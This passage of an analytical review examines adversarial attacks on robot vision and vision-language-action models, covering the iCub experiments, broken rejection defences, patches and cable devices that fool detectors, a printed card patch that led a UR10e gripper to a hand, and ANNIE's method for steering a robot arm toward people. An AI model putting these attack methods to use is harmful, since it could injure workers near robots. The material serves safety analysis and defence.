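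This model is fully readable, since an engineer can print its 10,000 weights as a picture and say exactly how much each pixel counts. An attacker can read the same picture and use the signs of the weights to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this attack on a real model of the same type, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, a change that still leaves the digits legible to people.

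### The iCub experiments

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) applied these attacks to a robot, and say they were the first to do so. They used the vision system of iCub, a research humanoid that learns to recognise objects a person shows it. The system crops the image to a square of 128 by 128 pixels around the object. A large network, already trained on general photographs, turns the crop into 4,096 numbers called deep features, and a small classifier uses these to name the object. When the human teacher corrects a mistake, the robot retrains only the classifier, because it lacks the computing power to retrain the network.

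The data consisted of about 20,000 images of 28 objects, recorded over four days. There were four objects of each of seven kinds, such as cups and plates, and a reduced set had one object of each kind. The attacks used 100 images per object and followed the gradient in small steps, much like projected gradient descent. They limited the total change to an image (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) rather than the change to each pixel. Any wrong answer counted as a success in one version, while in the other the attacker chose the wrong answer in advance, for example trying to get a pack of laundry detergent classified as a cup.

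Melis and colleagues plotted accuracy against the maximum change allowed to the image. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure because any system fails if the attacker can change enough. As the limit rose, accuracy fell about equally fast for a linear classifier and a nonlinear one. In one attack, they changed only the pixels of the detergent's label, to imitate a sticker. They ran all these attacks on stored images and didn't print a sticker or show one to the robot.

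Their defence was a rule for rejecting anomalous inputs. An altered image can land in an empty region of the feature space, far from every training image, where an ordinary classifier still picks some class with confidence. Melis and colleagues used a classifier whose scores fall with distance from the training images, and rejected an image if no object had a score above zero. iCub could then ask its teacher for the answer. (A protective system would have to slow or stop the arm instead.)

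With this rule, accuracy declined more slowly in most of the tests. Under very small changes it rose, probably because the attack moved images just far enough into the empty regions for the rule to reject them. A stricter threshold improved security further but rejected more unaltered images. The rule failed under larger changes because the altered image's features then fell among those of genuine images of the wrong object and no longer looked anomalous.

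Melis and colleagues argued that a small change to an image can mislead a robot because the network's mapping from images to features isn't smooth, meaning that nearby images can have distant features. They changed each image randomly and adversarially, by the same total amount. The random changes moved the features by an average distance of 0.022, and the adversarial changes by 2.386, about 108 times as far.

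That ratio doesn't show that the network's mapping is jagged, because a smooth mapping could give the same result. A linear score, for example, is perfectly smooth, yet with the 49,152 values in an iCub image, the worst change moves it about 222 times as far as a typical random change of equal size. The experiment does show that the network is extremely sensitive in a few directions.

### Later tests of rejection rules

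Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already broken ten other detection methods by designing an attack loss for each one. Several of the iCub researchers then revised their own approach. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) wrote that checking only the network's last layer isn't enough, because even small changes can make an attacked image look normal there. Their new rule checked several layers, and they set it to reject 10% of unaltered images. It withstood larger changes than the old rule did, but it still failed when the changes were large enough.

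Even that result was too optimistic, largely because the attack in the original test was weak. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that it often stopped too early or got stuck among images that the rule rejects. With more steps and a loss that steered around the rejection region, accuracy under attack on 100 test images fell from 75% to 3%.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for suspicion. Suppose an attack detector accepts every genuine image, and any altered image within a distance ε of a genuine one is either rejected or classified correctly. Someone could then use it to build a classifier that correctly classifies any image altered by at most ε/2, without rejecting any. The classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one the detector accepts, then returns that image's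 class. The search must succeed because the original is in range. Any image it finds lies within ε of the original, so the class must be correct.

The search would take far too long to run, but in principle it turns an excellent detector into an excellent classifier at half the distance. Tramèr applied this argument to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The tests were probably too weak, since it is less likely that so many teams had solved the harder problem without knowing it.

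### Where the weakness comes from

Researchers don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. The linear explanation makes the fewest assumptions. Deep networks consist largely of nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and small changes can add up in them as they do in the 10,000-pixel model. The success of the single-step attack supports this explanation, since the attack treats the network as linear. But adversarial training makes networks with the same kinds of parts considerably harder to fool, so near-linearity makes the weakness possible but doesn't determine how severe it is.

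Another explanation is that networks learn patterns people don't notice or use, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the right answer. If a faint texture happens to appear with workers in the training images, a detector may rely on it, and an attacker can erase it without changing anything a person would recognise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) called such patterns non-robust features. In its best-known experiment, researchers altered images so that a network would assign them to a different class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. Although every label looked wrong to a person, the new network still classified ordinary images well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are useful on real images. This helps explain why one attack can fool several networks, as they can all learn the same patterns.

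The explanation probably doesn't cover every case. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes a reply by Nakkiran, who proposed that some adversarial examples are bugs caused by limited data, overfitting or wrong labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned how useful the patterns are, and found that they work poorly when a network has to learn without labels or transfer what it learned to another task. The patterns are also not always invisible to people. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), when people guessed which label a machine would give to adversarial images, their accuracy was well above chance for most of them.

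The iCub explanation, lack of smoothness, seems to me mostly to describe the problem, since saying that a small change in the image causes a large change in the features is close to saying that adversarial examples exist. Melis and colleagues did draw a remedy from it, which is to retrain the network itself so that similar images get similar features, instead of adjusting the classifier on top.

### Opacity as a cause and as an obstacle

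The 10,000-pixel model is completely readable and still easy to attack, so unreadability cannot be the general cause of adversarial vulnerability.

A weaker claim might be true of deep networks, that the same property makes them both hard to read and easy to mislead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that this property is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. One neuron then responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to read. The features also interfere with one another, so an attacker can change many of them slightly and the effects add up in the feature that matters, much as small pixel changes do in the linear model.

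Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed more of them in, and vulnerability generally rose. They could not directly control superposition in a real image network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. This fits the linear model, which computes a single score and so has nothing to superpose.

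Some evidence suggests that readable designs can help. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) tested attacks on models that predict the emotion in music. The model built to be interpretable lost much less accuracy than the black-box models and was about as robust as adversarially trained models. This is only one model in a field far from robot vision, so it can't establish a general rule either.

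The other idea is that opacity stops engineers from finding and limiting the weakness. An attacker or an engineer can find an adversarial example using only a gradient, without understanding the network. Limiting the damage is much harder. But for the linear model, the largest possible shift is exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. An engineer can run a month of recorded images through the model and count how many people scored below 1.0, since no attack within that ε can hide the others.

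Reading a deep network's weights gives no such sum. Running attacks doesn't replace it, because, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out, a successful attack reveals one bad input and can't rule out a worse one. An unsuccessful attack reveals even less, as the fall from 75% to 3% showed. Researchers are trying to work out what networks' internal parts compute, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the results as incomplete and says the more detailed methods need too many resources for the largest models. Resources may matter less for a detector small enough to run beside a robot, but incompleteness matters just as much, since an attacker may use the part that nobody has explained.

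Opacity makes the risk harder to bound, but some mathematical methods can bound a network's output without anyone knowing what its weights represent.

### Are more robust networks easier to read?

Making a network harder to fool often makes it easier to interpret, at least by some measures, which suggests that robustness and readability are related. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of the network's score with respect to the pixels, so it reflects the same sensitivities that the attack exploits. In ordinary networks these maps look like noise, but after adversarial training they tend to be sparser and to follow the shapes of objects.

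The linear model suggests why. If an attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, training against the attack penalises that sum, which favours models that rely on few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained with a close variant of adversarial training, as the amount of data grows without limit and ε shrinks towards zero. Their experiments on larger networks supported the result. When they instead trained against attacks with a limit on the total squared change, one standard measure of sparsity didn't increase. A sparse map may therefore result more from the type of attack used in training than from any similarity between the network's concepts and ours.

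People prefer the sparser maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from 1 to 5. Adversarial training raised the average rating for "sufficient information" from 2.08 to 2.99 and for trust from 2.02 to 3.08. But it also made the maps less stable in one respect, since they sometimes changed noticeably when the network's output hardly changed. The study measured how convincing the students found the maps but did not test whether the maps helped them predict mistakes. If the maps don't improve those predictions, greater trust in them would be a disadvantage for a safety engineer.

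The internal evidence is mixed too. Gorton and Lewis found that a standard decomposition tool could more easily separate the features of more robust image networks, which suggests less superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects two of the explanations above by proposing that adversarial training makes the network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer to pack in. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that the effect depends on the task, and that adversarial training can instead increase the number of features when the task is simple for the size of the network.

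A model can use fewer features without having a simpler mechanism. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared a standard and a robust version of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. The robust version used 26% fewer features. Elimadi then measured how many of the model's 32,491 internal connections it took to reproduce a given share of its behaviour on the task.

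| Share of behaviour reproduced | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 connections | 1,000 connections |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model was simpler to explain when a rough account of the behaviour was enough. The robust model had a clear advantage only when the explanation had to be nearly complete. This is encouraging because safety work needs nearly complete explanations. But 2,000 connections is still a lot to read for one narrow language task, and a model that detects people may behave differently.

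Even very robust image networks remain far from human perception. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a given class, such as a cat. They repeated this many times and counted the independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For a standard network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The region of images that the network confidently assigns to a class is so large that it passes close to almost every image, and a small change is usually enough to move an image into it.

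Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, as this account predicts, but even the most robust networks' regions averaged about 250 directions. One of these networks classified 71% of images correctly under attack. For its most compact classes, such as deer and dogs, the method produced pictures that a person could recognise. For most other classes, the pictures still looked like noise, although the network classified them confidently.

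## Where can an attacker get in, and can a printed pattern put a worker's hand at risk?

Melis and colleagues attacked stored images, so no robot acted on a wrong output. To make a real arm do something dangerous, an attacker has to get false data into the system at some point between the scene the camera views and the command to the motors. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) listed specially crafted inputs among the open problems for cobots. Two years later, researchers stuck a printed pattern on a card and got an industrial arm to close its gripper on the hand holding the card.

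### From the scene to the motors

| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | What normally guards it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in view | A chance to put a pattern on a part, a box or clothing | Control over who and what enters the plant, and people who notice odd things |
| Lens | Close enough to touch it, or a clear line for shining light into it | A high mounting, a housing, regular inspection |
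| Camera cable | Time alone with the cable, or a role in supplying the camera | Enclosed cables and locked cabinets |
| Memory | A program running on the vision computer | User accounts, and the operating system's separation of programs |
| Network | A connection to the robot's network, and usually a flaw or an open service | Firewalls, separate networks, logins, software updates |
| Training data | A way to add or change examples before training | Checks on data sources, and tests of the finished model |
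| Model file | Permission to overwrite the file, or to tamper with an update | File permissions and digital signatures |

An attacker who can change only the scene or the lens succeeds only if the detector misreads the image. An attacker who can write to the cable, the memory or the robot's network has easier options, such as replacing the picture with old footage or changing the detector's output. Even a detector that never made a mistake would not prevent these attacks. A factory therefore needs ordinary computer security however robust its detector is, although that security won't prevent attacks through the scene, such as a sticker on a box.

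*The Translucent Patch* (2020) describes a see-through sticker for the camera lens that hides one class of object from the detector and leaves the others visible. In the paper's physical tests with stop signs, the sticker reduced average precision, a score that combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, by about 42%. Nobody tested it on people in a robot cell. If it worked there, the robot would still find its parts but miss the workers, and because production would continue as usual, nobody would have a reason to inspect the lens.

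An attacker can fool a camera without touching it by projecting light into the lens. *GhostImage* (2020) used a projector to create lens flare, the bright spots that appear when strong light enters a lens, and shaped the flare so that a detector reported a stop sign that wasn't there. A false object would usually only stop a cobot. A more worrying variant makes the detector misclassify a real object, for example by labeling an intruder as a bicycle. A system that slows down for people but ignores carts would be vulnerable to this.

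The model file holds the weights, and anyone who can replace it controls the detector. A digital signature lets the computer check that the file is the one the developer approved, but it can't reveal a fault introduced during training or protect the weights once the program has loaded them into memory. Training data is hard to guard because so much of it comes from outside. S2DeMa, for instance, learned to recognise people from a public photo collection. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports a demonstration in which poisoned training data led a robot to attack a mock hand when it heard one word.

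### A small computer in the camera cable

In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) carried out a cable attack by placing a small, cheap Raspberry Pi-type computer between a USB camera and the computer that runs the detector. The device adds a faint pattern to each image before passing it on, and it appears to the main computer as an ordinary camera, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the main computer. The pattern reaches the detector unchanged because the device alters the pixels directly, whereas a printed pattern looks different from every angle.

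The device adds the same pattern to every frame. Wu and colleagues computed this pattern, called a universal perturbation, in advance from 30 seconds of simulated driving so that it would work on most images. The attack is white-box, so it requires the detector's weights. With the pattern added, the detector reported an average of 346 objects per image on the same simulated map, and between 25 and 100 on six other maps.

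Those counts are of limited use for judging the danger to a worker because they cover only added boxes. A protective system that suddenly reports 346 objects will stop the robot, which is expensive but safe. The same method can also remove boxes, which would endanger someone. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the hardware, but they took their measurements on stored photographs and in simulated driving, without a robot arm.

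An attacker with a device in the camera cable may not need the model's weights. According to *Signing Right Away* (2025), MIPI CSI-2, a common link between an image sensor and its processor, carries video without encryption or any proof of origin. With an adapter that anyone can buy, an attacker can feed in fabricated video, which the receiving device accepts as coming from its own camera. Old footage of the cell with no one in it would hide a worker from any detector using that video, but a careful designer could check whether the arm in the footage matches the real arm's movements. The faint pattern is harder to notice because a supervisor looking at the screen still sees the real scene.

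The usual protection for a cable is physical. The controller should also stop the robot if the camera signal drops out, as it probably will while someone inserts the device. Neither measure helps if the manufacturer builds the attack into the camera, which Wu and colleagues point out is possible.

### Entry through the network

*CVE-2026-8153* (2026), a security notice from Universal Robots, which makes the UR3 and UR10e arms, describes a flaw in the company's PolyScope 5 robot software. The flaw let anyone who could reach one network port run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and an update fixes it. For customers who can't update immediately, Universal Robots recommends firewalls, switching off the affected service or restricting it to trusted computers. The company notes that its robots aren't meant to be reachable from the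 internet, so an attacker would normally have to get into the factory's network first.

That first step is getting easier. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on tests that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory. AI agents achieved every objective in eight industrial scenarios, and needed just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial controls. IOActive (2026), a security company, describes a study in which an AI agent received only the name of a consumer robot and access to it. IOActive concludes that a lack of specialist knowledge no longer holds attackers back.

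A new public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software gives some idea of how common the network route is. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that attackers could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed weaknesses over a network or from nearby, and that only 8 required touching the hardware. The database had confirmed evidence of a fix for only about half of 255 robot-specific weaknesses. It lists disclosed flaws, not attacks, and many of them affect machines that are not used in factories.

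An intruder on the network may be able to bypass the camera. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) records that one model of robot dog accepted certain internal messages without checking who had sent them. If a vision computer sent its results to a robot arm in the same way, an attacker could send the arm the coordinates of a worker's hand without fooling any detector. Network access can also help with attacks that use the camera. An intruder who only copies files can take the detector's weights and use them to design a patch, which then works in the scene without any further connection to the network.

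### The card picker

*Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (Jia, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of an attack of that kind on a complete robot system. A visitor holds out a card, and a UR10e arm takes it and puts it in a set place. An industrial company developed the system as a case study and presented it at a 2019 conference to show where AI in industry was heading.

The cycle starts when a camera near the arm detects a waving hand. A second camera, mounted on the gripper, then films the card. YOLOv3, a fast detector the developers trained to find cards, repeatedly outputs the position of the card's centre. Another program compares each position with the earlier ones. While the position keeps changing, the arm follows the card. Once the position has stayed the same for two seconds, the arm stops and the gripper closes.

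The camera guides the task here and isn't meant to protect anyone. Jia and colleagues left the UR10e's own safety functions on, including its limits on speed and force.

They assumed an attacker who knows the detector's structure and weights, knows how the second program decides when to grip, and can stick something on the card. They also assumed that the attacker can't alter any software because integrity checks would catch the changes. They argue that the two computers running the vision and decision programs are easier to reach than the robot's own controller, which they describe as well protected. That description looks too favorable after the 2026 flaw in PolyScope, but the rest of the assumption is reasonable, because reading a file takes less access than changing one and leaves less evidence.

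### What the patch had to do

YOLOv3 gives every candidate box an object score for whether it contains an object and a class score for what that object is. "Card" was the only class in this system. Jia and colleagues designed untargeted patches, which only had to make the detector report the wrong position for the card or miss it, and targeted patches, which had to make the detector report a card where the person's hand was.

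The targeted patch therefore had to lower the scores at the card and raise them at the hand. The researchers combined both aims in one loss and used its gradient to improve the patch step by step. This was much like the attacks on stored images, but it changed only the pixels inside the patch. A pattern on the card can affect the result for the hand beside it because the network's later layers combine information from large areas of the image.

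A pattern that fools the detector in one photograph usually fails in the next, when the card has moved or the light has changed. Jia and colleagues therefore optimised each patch on 50 photographs at once, with different cards, backgrounds and people, and varied its position and size. They also corrected for the way a printer changes colours. This preparation matters. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) also tested patches against YOLOv3, but made them with the default settings of a standard software library. Once printed, these patches lowered the detector's average confidence across five objects only from 0.96 to 0.88. Confidence fell furthest for the cup, to 0.58, which is still a detection at the usual threshold of 0.5.

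Hiding the card was easier than redirecting the gripper. The version of the loss that suppressed the card most strongly didn't reliably move the reported position to the hand. In some photographs, the researchers couldn't get the detector to treat the hand as an object, perhaps because the lighting or background was too similar to the hand. They also suspect that the detector sometimes mistook the patch for a small card.

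### Why two seconds of stillness didn't help

The two-second rule filters out brief errors. If the detector jumps to the wrong place for a single frame, the detected position changes and the gripper stays open. Suppose the camera delivers 25 frames a second and a patch misleads the detector in 90% of them. If those errors were independent, the chance of 50 wrong frames in a row, which is two seconds of video, would be 0.9^50, or about 1 in 200.

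But the same patch is in every frame, so the errors persist as they did with the crouching worker, although here someone has designed them to. The rule checks whether the detector's answer is steady, so a steady wrong answer passes. Jia and colleagues knew about the rule and fixed the false position while they optimised the patch, so that the detector would keep reporting the same place. They also accounted for the system's confidence threshold.

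The rule also closes the gripper at a bad moment. Someone who offers a card to a robot holds the card still, so their hand is still too. Once the system decides to grip, the detector stops running, so no later frame can correct the mistake.

Some of the attacks probably failed because of the rule. The researchers noticed that the gripper sometimes couldn't take a patched card even when the detector had drawn the right box. They suggest the patch made the reported position jump around too much for the system to act on, and that the delay between camera and gripper made this worse.

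### How many hands did the gripper hit?

| Test | Patch | Trials | Reported success | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Untargeted | 30 | 100% | Any shift in the reported centre of the card |
| Stored images | Targeted | 30 | 23.33% | The detector reported the hand as a card |
| Real arm | Untargeted | 20 | 90% | Unclear |
| Real arm | Targeted | 20 | 25% | The gripper hit the hand |

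The 100% success rate is less impressive than it looks because the smallest shift counted as a success was half a pixel in a 2,000 by 1,500 pixel image, which is too small to matter to a gripper. The average shift was 445 pixels, but this is hard to interpret because the system returns the corner of the image as the position when it finds no card. If the card is in the middle of the image, missing it counts as a shift of 1,250 pixels. The average would therefore be roughly the same if the patch hid the card completely in about a third of the images and barely moved its reported position in the rest. Either way, the patch disturbed the detector badly. A lost card is only a production problem, but in 7 of the 30 images the patch made the detector report a hand as a card, which is a safety problem.

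On the real arm, the targeted patch led the gripper to the hand in 5 of 20 trials. In the other 15, the gripper also missed the card but closed somewhere else. With so few trials, the true rate of reaching the hand could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49% (95% confidence interval). Even that range assumes the trials were independent, which they may not have been if several used the same patch, card and person.

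Jia and colleagues also combine both sets of trials into an overall success rate of 57.5%, which shouldn't be read as the share of attacks that hit a hand. They define success on the real arm as hitting the hand, but the untargeted patch wasn't designed to do that. It would be odd if its 18 successes in 20 trials were all hits when the patch designed to hit the hand did so in 5.

Their other figures suggest a simpler explanation. They report that the patches fooled the system in 95% of the 40 trials, or 38. That total includes all 20 targeted trials, leaving 18 untargeted ones, the same number they count as successes. So an untargeted "success" was probably any trial in which the gripper missed the card. Some of those misses may have caught a finger, since the person was holding the card, but the paper doesn't say how many, so only the five hand strikes can be counted with confidence.

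Jia and colleagues don't report results for unpatched cards or for cards with a random pattern of the same size. Both comparisons would have helped. Any sticker hides part of the card, and that alone might confuse a detector, although a random sticker seems unlikely to send the gripper to a hand five times in 20.

### How far the result carries over

The patch was easy to see. Jia and colleagues did not try to disguise it, and they admit that it looks unusual. A visitor would probably notice a garish square on a card. People might overlook it on a carton that already carries three labels and a barcode, but nobody has shown that a patch with the colours and shape of an ordinary label would work as well.

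The researchers relied on the arm's force limits, which were on throughout, to protect participants from severe harm. They recorded whether the gripper hit the hand but gave no measurements of force or pressure. The experiment therefore shows that a patch can cause unwanted contact, but not how severe the contact would be. Severity depends a great deal on the tool, and limits on the arm's joints don't necessarily limit how hard a separate gripper closes.

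The lack of any check for hands is the system's most serious gap and the easiest to close. Because the detector could recognise only cards, the vision software had no way to detect a hand between the gripper's fingers and stop them from closing. Jia and colleagues concede that a filter for hands might weaken the attack. They add that it would help only in tasks that involve hands, which is true but a weak objection, since most cobots work near people. A filter based on another network could also be vulnerable, but the attacker would have to fool both networks at once.

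Despite these limits, the experiment shows that someone without access to the software can use a printed pattern to cause an error in a guidance network that brings the robot into contact with a person. The success rate comes from one demonstration, so it is weak evidence about other robot cells.

### Newer detectors

YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and nobody seems to have repeated the card-picker experiment with a newer detector, but other work suggests that newer detectors can still be fooled. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes patches that hide the person wearing them. The loss used to design the patches simultaneously lowers the confidence scores for "person", pushes the boxes away from the body, and encourages the remaining boxes to delete one another during non-maximum suppression.

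Yan and colleagues measured how well a detector's results on patched images matched its results on the same images without a patch, where 100% means no change. On one set of stored photographs, the match fell to 7.4% for YOLOv8 and 7.0% for YOLOv9 when the patch was made for that detector. Patches made for the other detector had less effect, with matches of 12% and 26%. Yan and colleagues describe their attacker as knowing only the detector's outputs, but the strongest attacks used patches optimised on the detector under attack, so those results are closer to white-box results.

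Volunteers wore the printed version, a square 24 cm wide, in front of a camera. Yan and colleagues tested it at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, with the volunteers facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, and ran 20 trials for each combination. They report high success rates throughout, with the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 m.

It isn't clear how well this would transfer to a robot cell. A protective camera often has to find people several metres away, and the pattern would cover only a quarter as many pixels at 3 m as at 1.5 m. An overhead camera, like the one in the UR3 cell, would hardly see a patch on someone's chest. Unlike a burglar, a worker beside a robot arm wants the camera to detect them, so somebody else would have to get the pattern onto the worker's jacket or onto a box the worker carries.

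The closest recent test with real robots is *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), in which printed patches disrupted handling tasks. The robots ran models that turn images directly into movement, with no separate detector, and the patches were meant to disrupt a task involving a chosen object, not to make the robot hit a hand. In computer tests, moving the same patch to another object redirected the disruption to that object.

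### Has anyone done this in a factory?

No one seems to have publicly reported an attack on a robot's vision in a working factory, with a patch or by any other route. The hand strikes on the UR10e happened in a planned experiment.

Attackers have targeted industrial machinery through its control software, most famously with Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges wear out faster. Records conflict on whether the PolyScope flaw has been exploited. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation on 8 May, and Universal Robots wrote three days later that CISA had received no reports of any. But Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), a database entry last updated on 31 May, lists the flaw as exploited in real attacks. The later date could reflect new information, but the description names no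 victim or incident, so the claim remains unconfirmed. Even if the claim is right, those attackers went through the network and didn't need to fool a camera.

The lack of reports is some evidence that attacks with printed patches are rare. It makes sense that they would be, because a patch needs careful preparation for one particular system, and a criminal who wants money can instead stop a whole production line over the network. But the evidence is weaker than it would be for stolen parts, because a successful patch looks like an ordinary mistake. If a gripper closes in the wrong place, the maintenance team will probably blame the lighting or the camera's calibration and throw the printed card away. The computer's logs may not help either, since a patch changes nothing on the computer, and an attacker who came through the network might have deleted them. To find out, a plant would have to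 store the camera images from every failed grip where an intruder couldn't reach them, and have someone look at them.

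## What changes when one model turns images directly into movement?

In the card picker, an engineer could have put a filter for hands between the detector and the program that closed the gripper. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no place for such a check. It is a single neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs the robot's next movement. Developers like this design because one model can learn many tasks from recorded demonstrations, without anyone programming each one.

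### Seven numbers instead of a box

OpenVLA, a freely available VLA with about 7 billion weights, outputs seven numbers at each step. Three give the distance the gripper should move, three give the angle it should turn, and one opens or closes it. The model divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and picks one, much as a language model picks its next word. Other VLAs, such as π0, produce continuous values, and many plan several steps at once.

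A program can check the movement commands for excessive speed or a position outside the permitted area. But "4 mm to the left, close the gripper" is the same command whether the gripper is about to close on a bolt or a thumb. The model never outputs whether a hand is present, so engineers can't lower a confidence threshold or count missed detections. Researchers can look for this information in the model's internal features, but nobody labels those in advance. A separate protective system, such as a laser scanner, still works as before.

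### How errors build up

Each movement changes what the camera sees next, so one wrong step affects all the later ones. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, derive a limit on how far a robot can end up from a reference path after K steps:

δ_K ≤ L_u · (α^(K−1) ε_0 + α^(K−2) ε_1 + … + ε_(K−1))

Here ε_k is the error in the movement chosen at step k, and L_u limits how much an error in a movement can change the robot's next position. An existing deviation shrinks at each step if the factor α is below 1, because the robot corrects itself, and can grow if α is above 1.

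Suppose L_u is 1 and the model makes an error of 1 mm at every step for 100 steps. The limit is just under 10 mm if α is 0.9, 100 mm if α is 1, and 312 mm if α is 1.02. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so a robot with random errors usually stays well within the limit, but an attacker can make all the errors point the same way.

A programmed robot that follows a detector also gets a new image at each step, but its program can always calculate how to move from the current position to the box. A VLA has learned mostly from successful demonstrations, so once the arm has strayed, the images may be unlike anything in its training data, and its corrections become less reliable.

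Puthumanaillam and colleagues used this feedback for an attack that changes only the instruction. They searched for small misspellings that make the robot do the wrong thing. For example, "put the bowl on the staove" led it to put the bowl on a plate. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine VLA designs, and they also demonstrated it on hardware. Converting the text back to a standard command worked as a defence, but cleaning up odd characters wasn't enough. This conversion should be easy in a factory where the robot has only a short list of tasks.

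### A failed task can be harmless, and a completed one can hurt someone

Most attack studies on VLAs use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and count how often the robot fails, which is a poor measure of danger. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two camera faults, one that turns the image black and one that keeps repeating an old image. It tested two current VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T, using a wrist camera and one that films the whole scene.

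A version of π0.5 that received no data on the arm's own position almost always failed its task when the wrist camera's image went black or froze. It succeeded in 0% of runs with a black image and 0.7% with a frozen one. But contact forces stayed above 100 N for at least five steps in only 2% of runs with a black image, compared with 30% with a frozen one. A joint exceeded its speed limit in 21% of runs with a black image and 65% with a frozen one. A study that counted only failed tasks would miss these differences.

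Frozen images probably do more harm because they still look plausible. For the first 20 steps, the models' commands pointed in almost the same direction as they would have with live images. After 50 steps, the commands were almost unrelated to those that live images would have produced. An attacker with a device in the camera cable can exploit this by repeating old footage. A controller can catch the crudest version of this attack by checking for identical images, because a working camera always adds a little noise.

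Robots can also complete a task dangerously. Suh and colleagues ran π0.5 on a real WidowX, a small research arm, with the scene camera's image blacked out. The arm put a block in a bowl in nine of ten trials, but in two of those nine it touched something it shouldn't have. It made no such contact in ten trials with working cameras.

A robot that stops moving can still be unsafe. In one example from *RedVLA* (2026), a study that searches for unsafe VLA behaviour, a robot tried to open a drawer while another open drawer blocked its way. It hardly moved but kept pushing with more than 100 N. A task-success measure would count this only as a failure, but someone with a hand between the gripper and the drawer would be injured or trapped.

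### ANNIE's three conditions

Huang and colleagues tried to measure danger directly in *ANNIE*. They defined three conditions that a safe robot must meet:

| Condition | Type of violation | Simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A gripper holding a dangerous tool stays more than a set distance from people | Critical | Cutting an apple, opening a can, opening a box with scissors |
| The gripper and the objects it moves stay below set speeds | Dangerous | Placing a cup, a fork or an apple near or on a plate |
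| The robot touches nothing on a list of forbidden objects | Risky | Putting a sponge in a sink, pouring wine, taking coffee |

Letting go of an object at the wrong moment also counts as dangerous. The tasks run in a simulator with two cameras and a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm. Huang and colleagues generated 2,400 sequences of images and movements for training and testing.

A VLA has no score for "person" that an attacker could lower, and "bring the knife closer to the person" isn't a target for any single image, because the right direction depends on where the knife and the person are at that moment. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a helper network, the attack leader, to turn the long-term aim into a target for each frame. It works in four steps:

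1. The VLA computes its normal movement from the current image.
2. The leader looks at the same image and the chosen type of violation. It outputs a direction, which is −1, 0 or +1 for each of the three axes and for the gripper, and a single number for the strength.
3. The attack adds this change to the normal movement to get a target movement.
4. Projected gradient descent alters the image slightly until the VLA's output moves towards the target.

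In one comparison, the attack caused a violation in 50% of runs with the leader, compared with 30% when it always pushed the arm towards the person's expected position and 10% when it pushed in random directions. In one scenario, a version that altered only about one image in three still succeeded in every run.

### ANNIE's results

Huang and colleagues report average success rates of 52% for critical violations, 67% for dangerous ones and 50% for risky ones. These figures don't all match their own results for the two models they attacked, Baku and ACT:

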